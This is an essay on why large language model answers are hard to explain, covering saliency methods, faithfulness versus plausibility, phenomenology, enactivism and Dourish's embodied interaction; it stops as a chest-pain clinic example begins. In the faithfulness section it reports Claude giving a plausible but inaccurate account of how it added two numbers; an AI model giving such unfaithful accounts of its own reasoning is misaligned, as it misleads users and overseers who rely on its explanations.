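# Why the answers of large language models are hard to explain, and the case for explanations people can act on

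## What it means to explain a language model's answer

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and people consult them about medicine, law, code and cooking. The replies often include reasons, and users can ask for more, but it is hard to establish how closely those reasons match what happened inside the program. The field of explainable AI, or XAI, works on that problem and on the wider one of making automated decisions understandable to the people who build them, check them or are affected by them. In the broad sense, an explanation is anything offered to make an answer understandable, whether or not it succeeds.

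Suppose someone leaves cooked rice on the counter overnight, then asks a chatbot whether the rice is still safe to eat. The chatbot tells them to throw it away because bacteria may have grown in it. Why did it give that answer?

### From question to answer

The program first splits the question into tokens, which *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (Liao and Wortman Vaughan, 2023) defines as words, single characters or other strings. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and then works only with numbers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) follows these lists through the transformer, the design behind most current models. A transformer is a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information from earlier tokens to the current token's list, so the numbers for "it" can include information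 from the numbers for "rice". A second operation then transforms each list separately and adds the result to that list. Researchers call the numbers computed along the way activations. After the last layer, the program converts the last token's list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws one. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process for the next.

As a formula, the probability of a text of n tokens is

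P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

where the upright bar means "given". There is no separate term for reasons. "Throw it away" and "because bacteria may have grown in it" come out of the same procedure, token by token, each depending on the text so far. And because the program usually draws from the probabilities instead of always taking the top one, the same question can get a different reply on another try.

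In conventional software, a programmer might have written a rule about rice, and one could point to that line of code. Nobody wrote such a rule for the language model, which gets its behaviour from training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training as a process in which an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between simple processing units, called weights, whenever the model makes mistakes, over billions or trillions of examples. The resulting weights work, but nothing marks what each one does. Anthropic, which develops Claude, writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the strategies Claude learns are encoded in the billions of computations it performs for every word, and that they "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

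Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model generates these steps by the same procedure as the answer, so they may resemble a list of reasons without being one. They do become part of the text on which the answer depends.

### Several questions in one "why"

A person who asks why the chatbot said to throw the rice away could be asking what caused the output or what justifies it. The cause consists of the words in the question and the computations in the model that made that reply likely. The justification is that spores of the bacterium *Bacillus cereus* survive cooking, and at room temperature they can multiply and leave a toxin that reheating does not destroy. These facts are true regardless of the model, and a model could give the correct advice without relying on them, for instance because questions containing "overnight" and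 "still safe to eat" were nearly always answered "no" in its training text.

Another kind of explanation covers what would have changed the answer, such as whether the chatbot would have said the same if the rice had spent the night in the fridge, or only an hour on the counter. Philosophers call these explanations contrastive, since they answer "why this and not that?". Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, point out that one can produce arbitrarily many of them for a single output. The rice could have been in the fridge, it could have been bread, or the user could have phrased the worry differently, so there has to be some way to choose which of these contrasts matters.

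Finally, the person may only want to know what to do with their bowl of rice now. They might throw it away, look up official advice, or ask again with the detail they left out.

Answering one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. Learning that the word "overnight" raised the probability of "throw" partly answers the causal question, but it barely helps someone decide whether to trust the advice. Much of the disagreement about whether language models are explainable comes from people having different questions in mind.

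### Highlights, self-explanations and internal accounts

The oldest of the common methods scores the words of the input by how much they influenced the output. When a screen shows the scores as shades of colour, the result is a saliency map. A simple way to get a score is to delete a word and measure what happens to the probability of the original answer:

importance of word i = P(answer | full question) − P(answer | question without word i)

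If the probability of "throw" were 0.8 for the full question and 0.3 without "overnight", then "overnight" would score 0.5. Other methods use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in the numbers that represent each word. LIME, a widely used technique, makes many variants of the input with words missing, records the model's output on each, and fits a simple weighted sum that approximates the model's behaviour on inputs close to the original question. This weighted sum is called a surrogate because it stands in for the model, and its weights become the highlights. SHAP, which is based on game theory, estimates how much each word adds to many different combinations of the others and averages the results.

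All of these methods can miss how words work together. Rice left on the counter overnight is a problem, for example, although rice in the fridge and a coat on the counter are both fine. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) therefore compares highlights of single words, word pairs and paired phrases. In one fact-checking example, a paired-phrase method could link "the most populous county in the USA" in a claim with "Los Angeles County" in the evidence, a connection that no single highlighted word conveys. Paired phrases scored best on most of the properties that Sun measured, but highlights that captured more of what the model depended on tended to agree less with the ones human annotators chose.

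Word-scoring methods also don't fit chatbots well. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that they were first developed for linear models and early neural networks. A program that sorts film reviews into good and bad has one output to explain, while a chatbot's reply may run to hundreds of tokens, each with its own probabilities and so, in principle, its own map. Researchers have adapted the methods to long outputs, but the reader of a saliency map still has to infer how the highlighted words led to the answer. Someone who sees "overnight" highlighted will probably conclude that the model "knew about spoilage", which the map does not show. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats this as a second step in explaining behaviour, called social attribution, in which people read intentions into the causes.

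A self-explanation is fluent text in which a model gives reasons for its own answer. If the user asks for reasons afterwards, the model generates them from the question and the answer it has already given. If sampling had instead produced the answer "yes, just reheat it well", the same request could have produced an argument for reheating. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can influence it, but even a well-ordered chain may only justify an answer that other factors had already determined.

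Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out how a model computes its outputs from its activations and weights, rather than from the input words or the model's prose. Researchers look for features, which are patterns or directions in the activations that they can treat as one unit of meaning. If a feature is strong whenever a text concerns spoiled food, a researcher could suppress it and see whether the advice about the rice changes. Circuit tracing assembles many features into a graph of one answer. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the goal of mechanistic interpretability as an account of how the whole model works, whereas a highlight or a rationale deals with one output. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) draws a similar line, and reserves the word "explainability" for justifying single outputs in terms that users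 and other affected people can act on. A graph of features may fall short of that standard, even if it is excellent science, because it may give the person who asked about the rice nothing to act on.

### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) called for a clear distinction between two standards that researchers were already using to judge explanations, often without saying which. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that led to the model's output. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, as Anthropic found when it examined how Claude added 36 and 59. Asked how it got 95, Claude described the method children learn at school, adding the units and carrying the one. The researchers traced the computation and found one path that estimated the rough size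 of the total and another that worked out the last digit. The school method is a good justification of the answer, but it does not describe how Claude produced it.

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that self-explanations are plausible by default because of how developers train the models. This can mislead people who don't discount for it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that the more convincing an explanation was, the worse users became at spotting wrong answers.

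Researchers test faithfulness indirectly, because anyone who could judge it directly would already understand the model. For highlights, they delete the highlighted words and check whether the model's confidence in its answer falls, or keep only those words and check whether the answer stays the same. Both tests can produce unnatural text, such as "I left on the counter", and researchers may learn little about the original question from the model's reaction to it. A good score also doesn't guarantee that an explanation is useful for a particular purpose. Sun found that highlights could score well on faithfulness and still be poor indicators of whether a model had used a passage that came with the question. Jacovi and Goldberg had anticipated this problem. Because any explanation short of the full computation loses information, they proposed measuring faithfulness in degrees and asking whether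 it is sufficient for the use at hand.

They also describe an imaginary system whose explanations are useful but unfaithful. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, because highlighted punctuation would look silly and put them on their guard, but none of the highlights would show how the model reached its answer. So a study in which users make better decisions does not establish that the explanations were faithful. A faithful explanation can also be useless, because it may be far too long or technical to help anyone make a decision.

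### Who is asking

How faithful an explanation needs to be depends on what it is for. A developer who suspects that the model calls every food left out overnight unsafe, even dry bread, wants to find the cause of that pattern across thousands of questions, and has the time, tools and weights to look for it. An outside auditor wants something similar but often has to work without the weights, because the companies behind most of the strongest models don't release them. Liao and Wortman Vaughan distinguish functional understanding, which covers what a system can do and where it fails, from mechanistic understanding, which covers the parts and processes that make it work. They argue that the right choice depends on the person and the goal, and that end users need to control the application and rely on it to the right extent. Some people need explanations even though they never typed a question,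 such as someone who finds that a chatbot has described them incorrectly and wants to know what recourse they have.

Many users do not ask for explanations. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025) analysed the risks that chatbot users reported and classified only 1.23% of them under explainability and interpretability. Users tended to need explanations when the stakes were high and they had to verify something, and one user guessed that the average person "wants summaries, not the entire thinking logic". Explanations may matter more than the low figure suggests, since people seldom report a problem they have not noticed. Still, the figure suggests that an explanation has to be useful to people while they are using the chatbot.

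### Two filing schemes

In philosophy, an ontology is the set of things, categories and relations that a description assumes to exist. Two members of a family might file the same household papers differently, one by year and the other by subject (car, heating and health). Neither scheme is false, but "how much did the car cost us?" is easy to answer from the subject folders and tedious to answer from the year folders. Someone who saw the three subject folders and concluded that the family's life divides naturally into three parts would be mistaking a feature of the filing scheme for a fact about the family.

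Explanation methods also build in assumptions about what an explanation is. Mattioli and colleagues compared four gradient-based techniques for producing saliency maps and found that small technical changes brought in different assumptions. The plain gradient method treats the explanation as something that already exists in the model and can be calculated. A variant called integrated gradients can explain an input only relative to a reference input, such as a blank one, which the researcher has to choose. They also describe a trade-off that no choice of method removes. The entire model and its training data might count as a complete explanation, but nobody could understand it, while any version that a person can follow is only approximately correct. To produce such a version, somebody has to decide what to leave out and how to group the rest.

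In June 2026, four researchers at the University of Waterloo in Canada put these decisions at the centre of an argument about language models. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson and colleagues, 2026) claims that attempts to explain answers by looking inside a model meet two obstacles. The first is practical. Making sense of a large model takes special tools, heavy simplification and a lot of expert labour, and the results are still partial, so people can't rely on it as an everyday resource. The second is ontological. What needs explaining takes shape in use, through people's roles, tools and purposes, rather than existing complete inside the model, and the concepts in an account of the model's internals often come from the researchers who wrote it. Pafla and colleagues would call a system explainable only to the extent that it offers affordances, or possibilities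 for action, that let people predict, check, contest and repair what it does. They aim the argument at open-ended chat and accept that many existing methods work well for experts and for narrow tasks. They support it with conceptual analysis, other people's studies and short invented scenarios, but no new experiments. The scenarios can clarify distinctions, but it takes measurements of models to establish how real ones respond when someone changes one fact in a question, and studies of users to establish whether people make better decisions when a system offers them better affordances.

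## The philosophical argument that objects and context arise in action

Pafla and colleagues draw on a line of philosophy about a century old when they claim that what needs explaining takes shape in use. It began in phenomenology, the study of experience as people live it, and later writers brought it into psychology, design and cognitive science. Its claims about what exists are much harder to defend than its claims about how people learn and perceive.

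### The hammer

Pafla and colleagues use the difficulty of describing a hammer to argue that a certain arrangement of matter is not enough for people to see a hammer. A hammer with a wooden handle and a metal head would still be a hammer if the handle were plastic, and any list of parts leaves something out, such as the scratch from the last missed nail. People see a hammer, they argue, because they have hammered, passed hammers to each other and watched others drive nails.

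The German philosopher Martin Heidegger argued in *Being and Time* (1927) that the less we stare at a hammer and the more we use it, the better we encounter it as what it is. He called the kind of being that a tool has in use readiness-to-hand. A carpenter who is hammering well hardly notices the hammer, because her mind is on the shelf she is building. If she stops to study the hammer's shape and colour, she encounters it as present-at-hand, an object with properties. Heidegger also argued that a tool cannot be a tool on its own. A pen belongs with ink, paper, a table and a room, and people grasp this whole arrangement before they pick out any single item in it.

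The word "heavy" means different things in the two attitudes. In a passage reproduced on the website For Work / Against Work, Heidegger considers a hammer that is too heavy. To the carpenter, this means the hammer is wrong for the job. Someone who puts it on a scale learns its weight, but whether it is too heavy depends on the job.

Pafla and colleagues say that a tool becomes present-at-hand when it fails, but they skip a middle stage in Heidegger's account. Heidegger described tools that are broken, missing or in the way as un-ready-to-hand, and insisted that a damaged tool is still not just a thing lying there. A carpenter with a loose hammer head notices the head as something to fix, because she still wants her shelf. This middle stage better describes someone who doubts a chatbot's answer about last night's rice, because they are still trying to decide about dinner rather than studying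 language models with detachment.

Dotov, Nie and Chemero (2010), in *A Demonstration of the Transition from Ready-to-Hand to Unready-to-Hand*, looked for this middle stage in the laboratory. Students used a computer mouse to keep a fleeing dot inside a pen on the screen, rather like a dog herding a sheep, while counting backwards aloud by threes. About halfway through each one-minute trial, the pointer jumped around its proper position for three seconds. The researchers tracked the hand and asked how strongly its fluctuations at one moment were related to later ones. Their measure was the exponent α in

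F(n) ∝ n^α

where F(n) is the typical size of the fluctuations in a stretch of n measurements. An α of 0.5 means that the fluctuations are unrelated, and a higher value means that they persist over time. Dotov and colleagues took a value clearly above 0.5 as a sign that hand and mouse were working as a single system. It fell while the mouse misbehaved and recovered afterwards. In a second experiment, with a six-second fault, people also counted more slowly during the fault.

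The analysis covered six people in the first experiment and nine in the second, and the researchers measured attention only through the counting. α is also hard to interpret, because the fault consisted of random jumps, and a hand chasing random jumps may well move more randomly whether or not a working tool is part of the mind. The study therefore gives modest support to the idea that a faulty tool draws attention to itself, and much less to the idea, which Dotov and colleagues also favour, that a working mouse is literally part of the user's cognitive system.

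### "I can"

Heidegger had access to an unpublished manuscript by Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, in which the body has a central place. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Edmund Husserl* explains his notion of the "I can" with the example that a person can feel able to nod without nodding. Such abilities give perception an if–then form. Someone who sees the corner of a house expects that if they walk round it, they will see more of the house. This expectation may be wrong, for instance if only the facade is still standing.

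Pafla and colleagues adopt this form when they say that understanding is partly knowing "if I do this, that will happen". But Husserl was describing the order of experience and deliberately set causes aside, which a chatbot user can't do. If they expect the advice to change when they add that the rice was in the fridge, that expectation is useful only if the detail affects what the model computes.

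The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty tied the "I can" to what he called the body schema, a practical know-how that organises which actions are open to a person. This schema can include tools. Brey (2000) notes in *Technology and Embodiment in Ihde and Merleau-Ponty* that a blind man normally perceives the ground through his cane, rather than perceiving the cane as one more object.

Much of Merleau-Ponty's evidence came from Schneider, a patient wounded in the back of the head by a shell splinter. Schneider could reach for his tools at work but had trouble pointing to a place on his own body, although the two movements use much the same muscles. In *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945), Merleau-Ponty described a similar pattern in Schneider's thinking. Most people see at once that the eye is to light as the ear is to sound, but Schneider first had to work out that both are sense organs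 and then infer that they do something similar. Merleau-Ponty concluded that explicit sorting into categories is a roundabout method used by someone who has lost the ordinary way of understanding. One injured man is weak evidence for a general theory of thought, but the case shows that a person can have the right categories without the easy grasp that usually goes with them. A reader given a correct list of the factors behind a model's answer could be in the same position.

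### From Gibson's affordances to Norman's doors

In 1979 the American psychologist James Gibson described possible actions more compactly as affordances, which are what the surroundings offer to a creature with a certain body and skills. A knee-high ledge affords sitting to an adult and climbing to a toddler. These affordances depend on both the ledge and the person's body and skills, so they are neither properties of the ledge alone nor matters of opinion. Gibson also held that people perceive affordances directly while they are active, without first measuring the ledge and then working out what to do with it.

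Designers adopted the idea but had to change it, because people can be wrong about what a device allows. A door that only opens with a push may have a handle that looks made for pulling. Donald Norman, whose 1988 book on everyday things made the word "affordance" popular among designers, later distinguished the affordance from the signifier, the cue people use to recognize it. Designers can use that distinction to describe false cues and hidden possibilities. In 1991, William Gaver urged designers to make affordances detectable, often in sequence. For instance, people can feel that a round door knob turns only after they grasp it. Pafla and colleagues note that Gaver also warned about timing and context.

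The distinction between signifiers and affordances is useful for chatbot interfaces. A button marked "Why this answer?" is a signifier suggesting that the user can inspect the reasons for an answer, but if pressing it only makes the model write another paragraph, it affords only more text. The user could learn a good deal by changing one detail in the question and sending it again, but usually nothing on the screen suggests doing so.

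Norman's version fits the ordinary view that objects are simply there and people perceive them well or badly. Pafla and colleagues go further, drawing on enactivism to argue that what people can do with things helps determine which things there are.

### A fielder without a forecast

Enactivism took shape in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch. Shaun Gallagher surveyed the field in 2023. Enactivists reject the view that a mind works by building inner models of a ready-made world and consulting them before it acts. They think the basic unit of mind is the ongoing interaction of brain, body and surroundings. They built on Merleau-Ponty's work. He accused realists and idealists alike of presupposing such a world, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Maurice Merleau-Ponty*.

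Robotics provides an example of what enactivists object to. Engineers label pictures of blades with the word "cutting" and train software to label new pictures the same way. This raises what philosophers call the hard problem of content, which is to explain what makes an internal state of the software stand for cutting, rather than for a shiny edge or the labellers' habits, and what keeps that state accurate when the world changes. Enactivists hope to avoid this problem, at least for basic skills, by explaining those skills without internal content.

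Their favourite case is a baseball fielder running to catch a high ball. One might suppose that the fielder estimates the ball's speed and angle, predicts where it will land and runs there. There is an easier way. Ignore air resistance, and suppose that the ball travels towards the fielder at horizontal speed v and stays in the air for a total time T. If the fielder is already standing at the landing point, then at time t the ball is ½gt(T − t) above eye level, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and v(T − t) away along the ground. The tangent of the angle at which the fielder looks up is the height divided by the distance:

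tan(angle) = ½gt(T − t) / v(T − t) = gt / 2v

The unknown landing time cancels out, and what remains grows at a constant rate. So if the tangent climbs steadily, the fielder is in the right place. If the climb slows down, the ball will drop in front, and the fielder should run in. If it speeds up, the ball will go overhead, and the fielder should run back. A fielder who keeps watching the ball and adjusting their stride so that the climb stays steady will arrive where the ball does, without ever having known where that was.

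Researchers cannot tell the two accounts apart from running paths alone, because a good forecast and a good optical rule both bring the fielder to the ball. A virtual ball helps because an experimenter can bend its path in mid-flight. A fielder who relied on an early forecast would keep running to the wrong place until they made a new forecast, while one who followed the optical rule would respond as soon as the image changed. Pafla and colleagues cite a 2009 virtual-reality study of this problem by Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren to support their claim that fielders solve the task as they run.

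If fielders do follow the rule, they can catch a ball without an inner model of its flight, even though the task is hard and seems to require one. But the fielder's nervous system still has to register whether the ball's image is speeding up, and a defender of representations can call that a small representation. The method also depends on the ball staying in view. A person can't see the *Bacillus cereus* in a bowl of rice, or what would have happened in the fridge, and the fielder's method has no obvious extension to thinking about such things.

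### The stadium wave

Meaning can also arise between people without any of them planning it. Two strangers meet in a narrow corridor, both step to the same side, then both step to the other. For a few seconds the interaction keeps itself going, although both want it to end. In 2007 Hanne De Jaegher and Ezequiel Di Paolo introduced the term participatory sense-making for cases where an interaction becomes self-sustaining and the people in it make sense of things through their coordination.

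Pafla and colleagues use the wave in a sports stadium as a simple case. Each spectator stands up and sits down, and the pattern that travels round the stadium consists only of these movements. Yet the pattern also affects the spectators, because those who see it coming know when to stand. What counts as context depends on the wave. Seating order, sightlines and timing matter, but clothes, personalities and even the match being played do not. They therefore claim that context is whatever the activity makes relevant, rather than everything that is true in the stadium. They use this claim to sharpen a warning by Paul Dourish, a researcher on human–computer interaction, that context is not just information, and they doubt that giving a language model more and more text will determine what is relevant.

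The wave supports the claim that action makes facts relevant, but not the claim that action brings them into existence. The seats were next to each other before anyone got up, and the wave made that matter. If the crowd had agreed that only people in red shirts should stand, shirt color would have mattered, but the shirts would already have been red. Similarly, where the rice spent the night, on the counter or in the fridge, was already a fact when someone thought of eating it and made it relevant. A system that lacks that fact can't use it, however well it takes part in the conversation.

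### Cause or part

Critics of enactivism think it confuses what causes thinking with what thinking consists of. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa raised this objection in 2001 against the idea that minds extend into the environment, and Ned Block raised it against a related theory of perception. Floodlights help a fielder see the ball without being part of the fielder's mind, and the critics see no reason to treat the ball, or the mouse in a student's hand, any differently.

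The objection relies on a familiar picture of constitution, in which a block of marble constitutes Michelangelo's *David* because the two occupy the same place at the same time. A cause, by contrast, comes before its effect. If constitution always works as it does with the marble and the statue, then whatever merely leads up to a thought cannot be part of it.

Michael Kirchhoff and Julian Kiverstein reply that constitution can also extend over time. A stadium wave, for example, consists of people standing up one after another, so no single moment contains all of it. Each movement helps cause the next and is also part of the wave. The same is true of a melody or a game of chess. So being a cause does not rule something out as part of a process.

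That answers the general objection but leaves particular cases open. The architect who placed the seats close together also helped cause the wave but is not part of it. Enactivists need a way to tell parts from mere causes, and Pafla and colleagues point to mutual influence, in which the movements make up the wave and the wave in turn guides the movements. This test excludes the architect and the floodlights, but it still includes many things. A thermostat and the room it heats influence each other, and one may call them a single system, but that does not make the room part of the thermostat. Likewise, a fielder and a ball, or a student and a mouse, may form one system for the purposes of physics or motor control without forming one mind. The further claim that they form one mind depends on the enactivist view of what a mind is, which is the view in dispute.

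Designers don't need to settle the dispute over whether the keyboard is part of the user's mind. A user who changes "on the counter" to "in the fridge" only needs the edit to cause a change in the advice that they can rely on.

### Enactivists and their opponents on language models

Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, applied enactivism to language models. They argue that the usual claims about what these models can do rest on two assumptions: that a language is a complete thing that can be captured, and that the data contain everything essential about it. They see language instead as something people do together. At a job interview, two strangers are already coordinating as interviewer and candidate before either speaks, and each remark responds to one tension in the situation and creates another. People also have something to lose, beginning with bodies that would fall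 apart if they stopped eating and acting. Birhane and McGann find that language models lack embodiment, participation and this precariousness, and conclude that the models are not linguistic agents in the way humans are.

They compare a model's output with an Airbus, which flies without teaching us much about hummingbirds. The comparison is fair, but engineers can still explain how an Airbus stays in the air, and pilots learn how it will respond by flying it. Even if a chatbot doesn't take part in conversation as people do, people may still be able to learn to understand it as a machine, either by studying its inner workings or by using it.

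Some philosophers hold the contrary view that internal states of a language model can be about the world. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the lists of numbers inside a model trained only on text could refer to dogs or rainstorms. Following mainstream theories of representation, they set two conditions. The state has to carry information about the thing, even if only indirectly, and training has to have favoured the state because carrying that information helped the system to succeed. Text meets the first condition because the people who write it live in the world. The second can be met when developers further train chatbots to give accurate answers, because accuracy depends on how the world is and so this training can favour states that track the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough.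 Models trained only to predict legal moves in a board game, for example, can learn to encode the positions on the board in ways that affect their output.

This is a direct reply to the hard problem of content, and if it works, a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. Putting a language model in charge of a robot does not by itself make the model's states refer to anything new. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary, Wojciech Kryszak objects that engineers also tune the simple controllers in industrial machines to guide successful behaviour, and that in both cases humans judge the success. One could accept the comparison and grant such controllers very simple contents, since Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that a system with contents understands language or has a mind.

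Their position helps Pafla and colleagues in one respect. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the contents of a model's states may be partly or wholly alien, because its training was so unlike a human life. A researcher who labels such a state "spoiled food" could then be imposing a human category on it, a mistake Brian Cantwell Smith calls an inscription error. So one can worry about borrowed concepts without being an enactivist, and can even worry more, because on this view the state has a definite content that the label could get wrong.

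### A weak reading and a strong one

The claim that the thing to be explained takes shape as people use it has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, people come to understand a thing largely by acting on it, and which facts about it they need depends on their purposes. On the strong reading, the thing does not exist apart from the activity.

The classic texts do not fully support either reading. Husserl was mainly interested in knowledge, and Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty turned his findings into claims about being. Heidegger denied that readiness-to-hand is a "subjective colouring" that people add to neutral stuff, so he went further than the weak reading. But he also wrote that "Being (not entities) is dependent upon the understanding of Being", and he allowed that entities continue to be when nobody is there to understand them. On this view, nothing would be a hammer without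 carpentry, though there could still be a piece of steel on a stick.

Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, comes closer to the strong reading for language models. She argues that a model has no fixed answers before it is prompted, and that the prompt helps produce the answer. As evidence, she shows that earlier Google models gave different answers to nearly equivalent questions, such as how important religion is and how unimportant it is. She draws an analogy with Bell's theorem, a result in quantum physics that rules out certain hidden properties that would fix a measurement's outcome in advance.

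She is right that it makes little sense to ask what a model "really thinks" about religion if the answer flips with the wording. But the analogy with physics fails where it matters for explanation. A language model's weights are stored on a disk, and anyone with access can read them. Given the same weights, prompt and random draws, the program will compute the same numbers again, apart from small rounding differences between machines. The answer did not exist before the question, just as a calculator doesn't hold the sum of two numbers before someone types them in. But once someone asks the question, there is a fact about which computation took place.

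So the strong reading holds for some things but not others. A stadium wave does not exist apart from the people making it, and whether a chatbot's reply amounts to medical advice depends at least partly on how people treat it. But the computation that made "throw it away" a likely output happened in a data centre, and would have happened in the same way if the user had closed the window without reading the reply. Pafla and colleagues conclude that research on a model's internals misses the place where the thing to be explained comes about. That follows for a wave or a conversation, but the inside of the model is the right place to look for what caused the output.

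Their design proposals still hold, because they need only the weak reading. If people understand systems largely by trying things out, then a system that responds dependably to their changes will be easier to understand than one that only describes itself. Calling only such systems "explainable" is a further choice about terminology, which no theory of objects requires. The weak reading is also limited, because people learn plenty from being told. For example, they can learn that a hotplate stays hot after the light goes off without touching it.

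## Dourish's embodied interaction and a test for usable explanations

Pafla and colleagues take their standard for a usable explanation from Paul Dourish, a computer scientist who worked at Xerox in the 1990s and later at the University of California, Irvine. Dourish is known for bringing phenomenology into computer interface design, but he started from a practical problem. People using a machine must repeatedly decide what to do next, so they need some idea of what the machine is doing.

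### Half a photocopying job

*Accounting for System Behaviour* (Dourish, 1995) describes someone using a digital photocopier to make six copies of a ten-sheet document. The machine runs out of paper after thirty of the sixty sheets. Copiers differ in the order they print, so it may have made three complete copies or the first half of all six. Someone with a meeting in five minutes could use three complete copies but not six half-copies.

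The control panel may not be able to show which it is. Dourish assumed that programmers had written the panel's software separately from the copier's, so that one panel could run many services. One remedy is to build the details of each service into the panel, which makes the display accurate, but programmers then have to rewrite the panel whenever someone adds a service. The other remedy is for the panel to infer what is happening from low-level signs such as network and disk activity. That works with any service, but the display can be wrong or out of step with the machine.

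In *Organising User Interfaces Around Reflective Accounts*, Dourish, Adler and Smith proposed a third option, in which the copying software itself supplies a description of its activity, called an account. An account has to explain how any state that the user can observe came about. It also has to be causally connected to the machine's behaviour in both directions, so that changing either one changes the other. A user who saw six half-finished copies could then edit the account to make the copier finish them one at a time.

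A chatbot's self-explanations don't reliably meet either requirement. They may be unfaithful, and if the user crosses out one of the reasons, the next answer may still depend on it.

The word "account" echoes ethnomethodology, a branch of sociology that studies how people make their everyday actions intelligible to one another. Lucy Suchman had brought it into computing with a study of people using a photocopier. Ethnomethodologists call an action accountable when others can see what kind of action it is. For example, people recognise "hello" as a greeting from when and how someone says it. In *Embodied Interaction*, an article from late 1999, Dourish recalls an argument he and Graham Button had made that software often lacks this quality. Programmers hide the workings of a component behind a few simple commands, which makes large programs manageable but leaves users with little information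 when they have to fit their own work around it.

### Hand, mouse and cursor

The 1999 article also explains coupling, by which Dourish means how closely two things are coordinated and what keeps them that way. On a working computer, the cursor follows the mouse and the mouse follows the hand, so the user can think about choosing a menu item or saving a file. Each link can fail separately, as when the mouse reaches the edge of its pad or breaks, or when the computer is too busy to respond to a click. To the user, the same patch of screen can be a group of pixels, a button or the print command, depending on how the user's actions connect with it.

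Dourish concluded that people need to control the coupling as well as benefit from it, because they must be able to step back from a tool to examine it. That put him at odds with designers who wanted interfaces to disappear. "An invisible pen would be a hard thing to use," he wrote. A writer can stop noticing a pen while using it, as a carpenter does a hammer, but still has to find it when it runs dry. Pafla and colleagues rely on this argument, although they credit it to a later text by Dourish that does not contain it. The argument fits chatbots well, since their interface is often a single text box with few signs of what the program is using to produce its answer.

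*Where the Action Is* (Dourish, 2001) develops these ideas into a general theory of embodied interaction. Its main claim is that people create and communicate meaning by using a system, so designers can't fix the meaning in advance. For example, a couple might use a spreadsheet sold for budgeting to plan their wedding seating, so that each row represents a table of guests. Nova (2007), in *The designer's stance*, quotes a passage in which Dourish argues that designers control what is in the software but not the setting in which people use it, so they should concentrate on helping users understand the tool rather than on prescribing how to use it.

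In *Seeking a Foundation for Context-Aware Computing*, an essay from the same year, Dourish counts conversations as embodied because the participants create the conversation's order as they go along, at a particular place and time. Embodiment in this sense has little to do with having a body, and Dourish later summed it up as "availability for engagement".

### Two views of context

In the early 2000s, engineers were building devices that responded to their surroundings, such as electronic tourist guides. They needed a definition of context and usually gave a list: location, time, the people nearby, and perhaps lighting and noise level. *What We Talk About When We Talk About Context* (Dourish, 2004) identifies four assumptions behind such lists and offers an alternative to each.

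| | Context as something to represent | Context as something people do |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | Information that software can encode | A relation: a thing is or isn't relevant to some activity |
| Its limits | Designers can define them in advance | They shift as the activity goes on |
| Its stability | The same each time the activity takes place | Particular to each occasion |
| Its link to activity | Separate: the activity happens inside it | The activity produces and maintains it |

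Suppose two people are discussing a novel in a café. The café is only background until one of them says it is too public and they should go somewhere else. Their location is now the topic, and nobody could have listed in advance when that would happen. Dourish therefore wanted designers to ask how people reach and keep a shared understanding of what matters while they do something together.

He considered the two views incompatible. But language models weaken two of the assumptions he attacked, because nobody has to decide in advance which facts a chatbot can take into account. If a user mentions halfway through a conversation that the person who will eat the rice is pregnant, that can affect everything that follows, although no designer provided a field for it. The difficulty is now on the user's side. People in a café can usually tell what the other person considers relevant from what that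 person responds to or ignores, and they can object. A chatbot's user often can't tell whether a detail affected the answer or whether the answer depends on an unstated assumption.

Dourish suggested reversing context-aware computing, so that systems show people the conditions under which the systems are operating. A laptop that moves between home, office and hotel networks usually hides the differences between them, but its owner needs to know those differences to decide whether the connection is secure enough for a bank transfer. Dourish and David Redmiles were working on displays that would show them. A comparable display for a chatbot might list the documents it had searched and the earlier messages still in its input.

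Such displays help only people who can read them. Dourish describes an apprentice shoemaker who, on his first day, sees pieces of leather that differ in size, shape and colour. As he learns the trade, he starts to see how durable each piece is, how easy it is to work and what it would be good for. Similarly, a cardiologist can act on a display of troponin levels in ways that most patients cannot.

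In *Where the Action Was, Wasn't, Should Have Been, and Might Yet Be* (2013), Dourish expressed frustration that readers of his book had taken "embodied" as a label for one class of systems, mainly those that people operate by handling physical objects. He had meant that ordinary desktop computing is embodied too, and that the question is how it is embodied. He also called the chapter on design the weakest in the book. By his standards, typing to a chatbot is also embodied interaction, so Pafla and colleagues had to add a test to his theory to separate explainable systems from the rest.

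### A rule for chest pain

The test asks whether a system exposes lasting structure that people can inspect, change and hold to account. Pafla and colleagues illustrate it with an invented urgent-care clinic that has to decide which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day, which the clinic calls fast-tracking. At first, the clinic uses a score:

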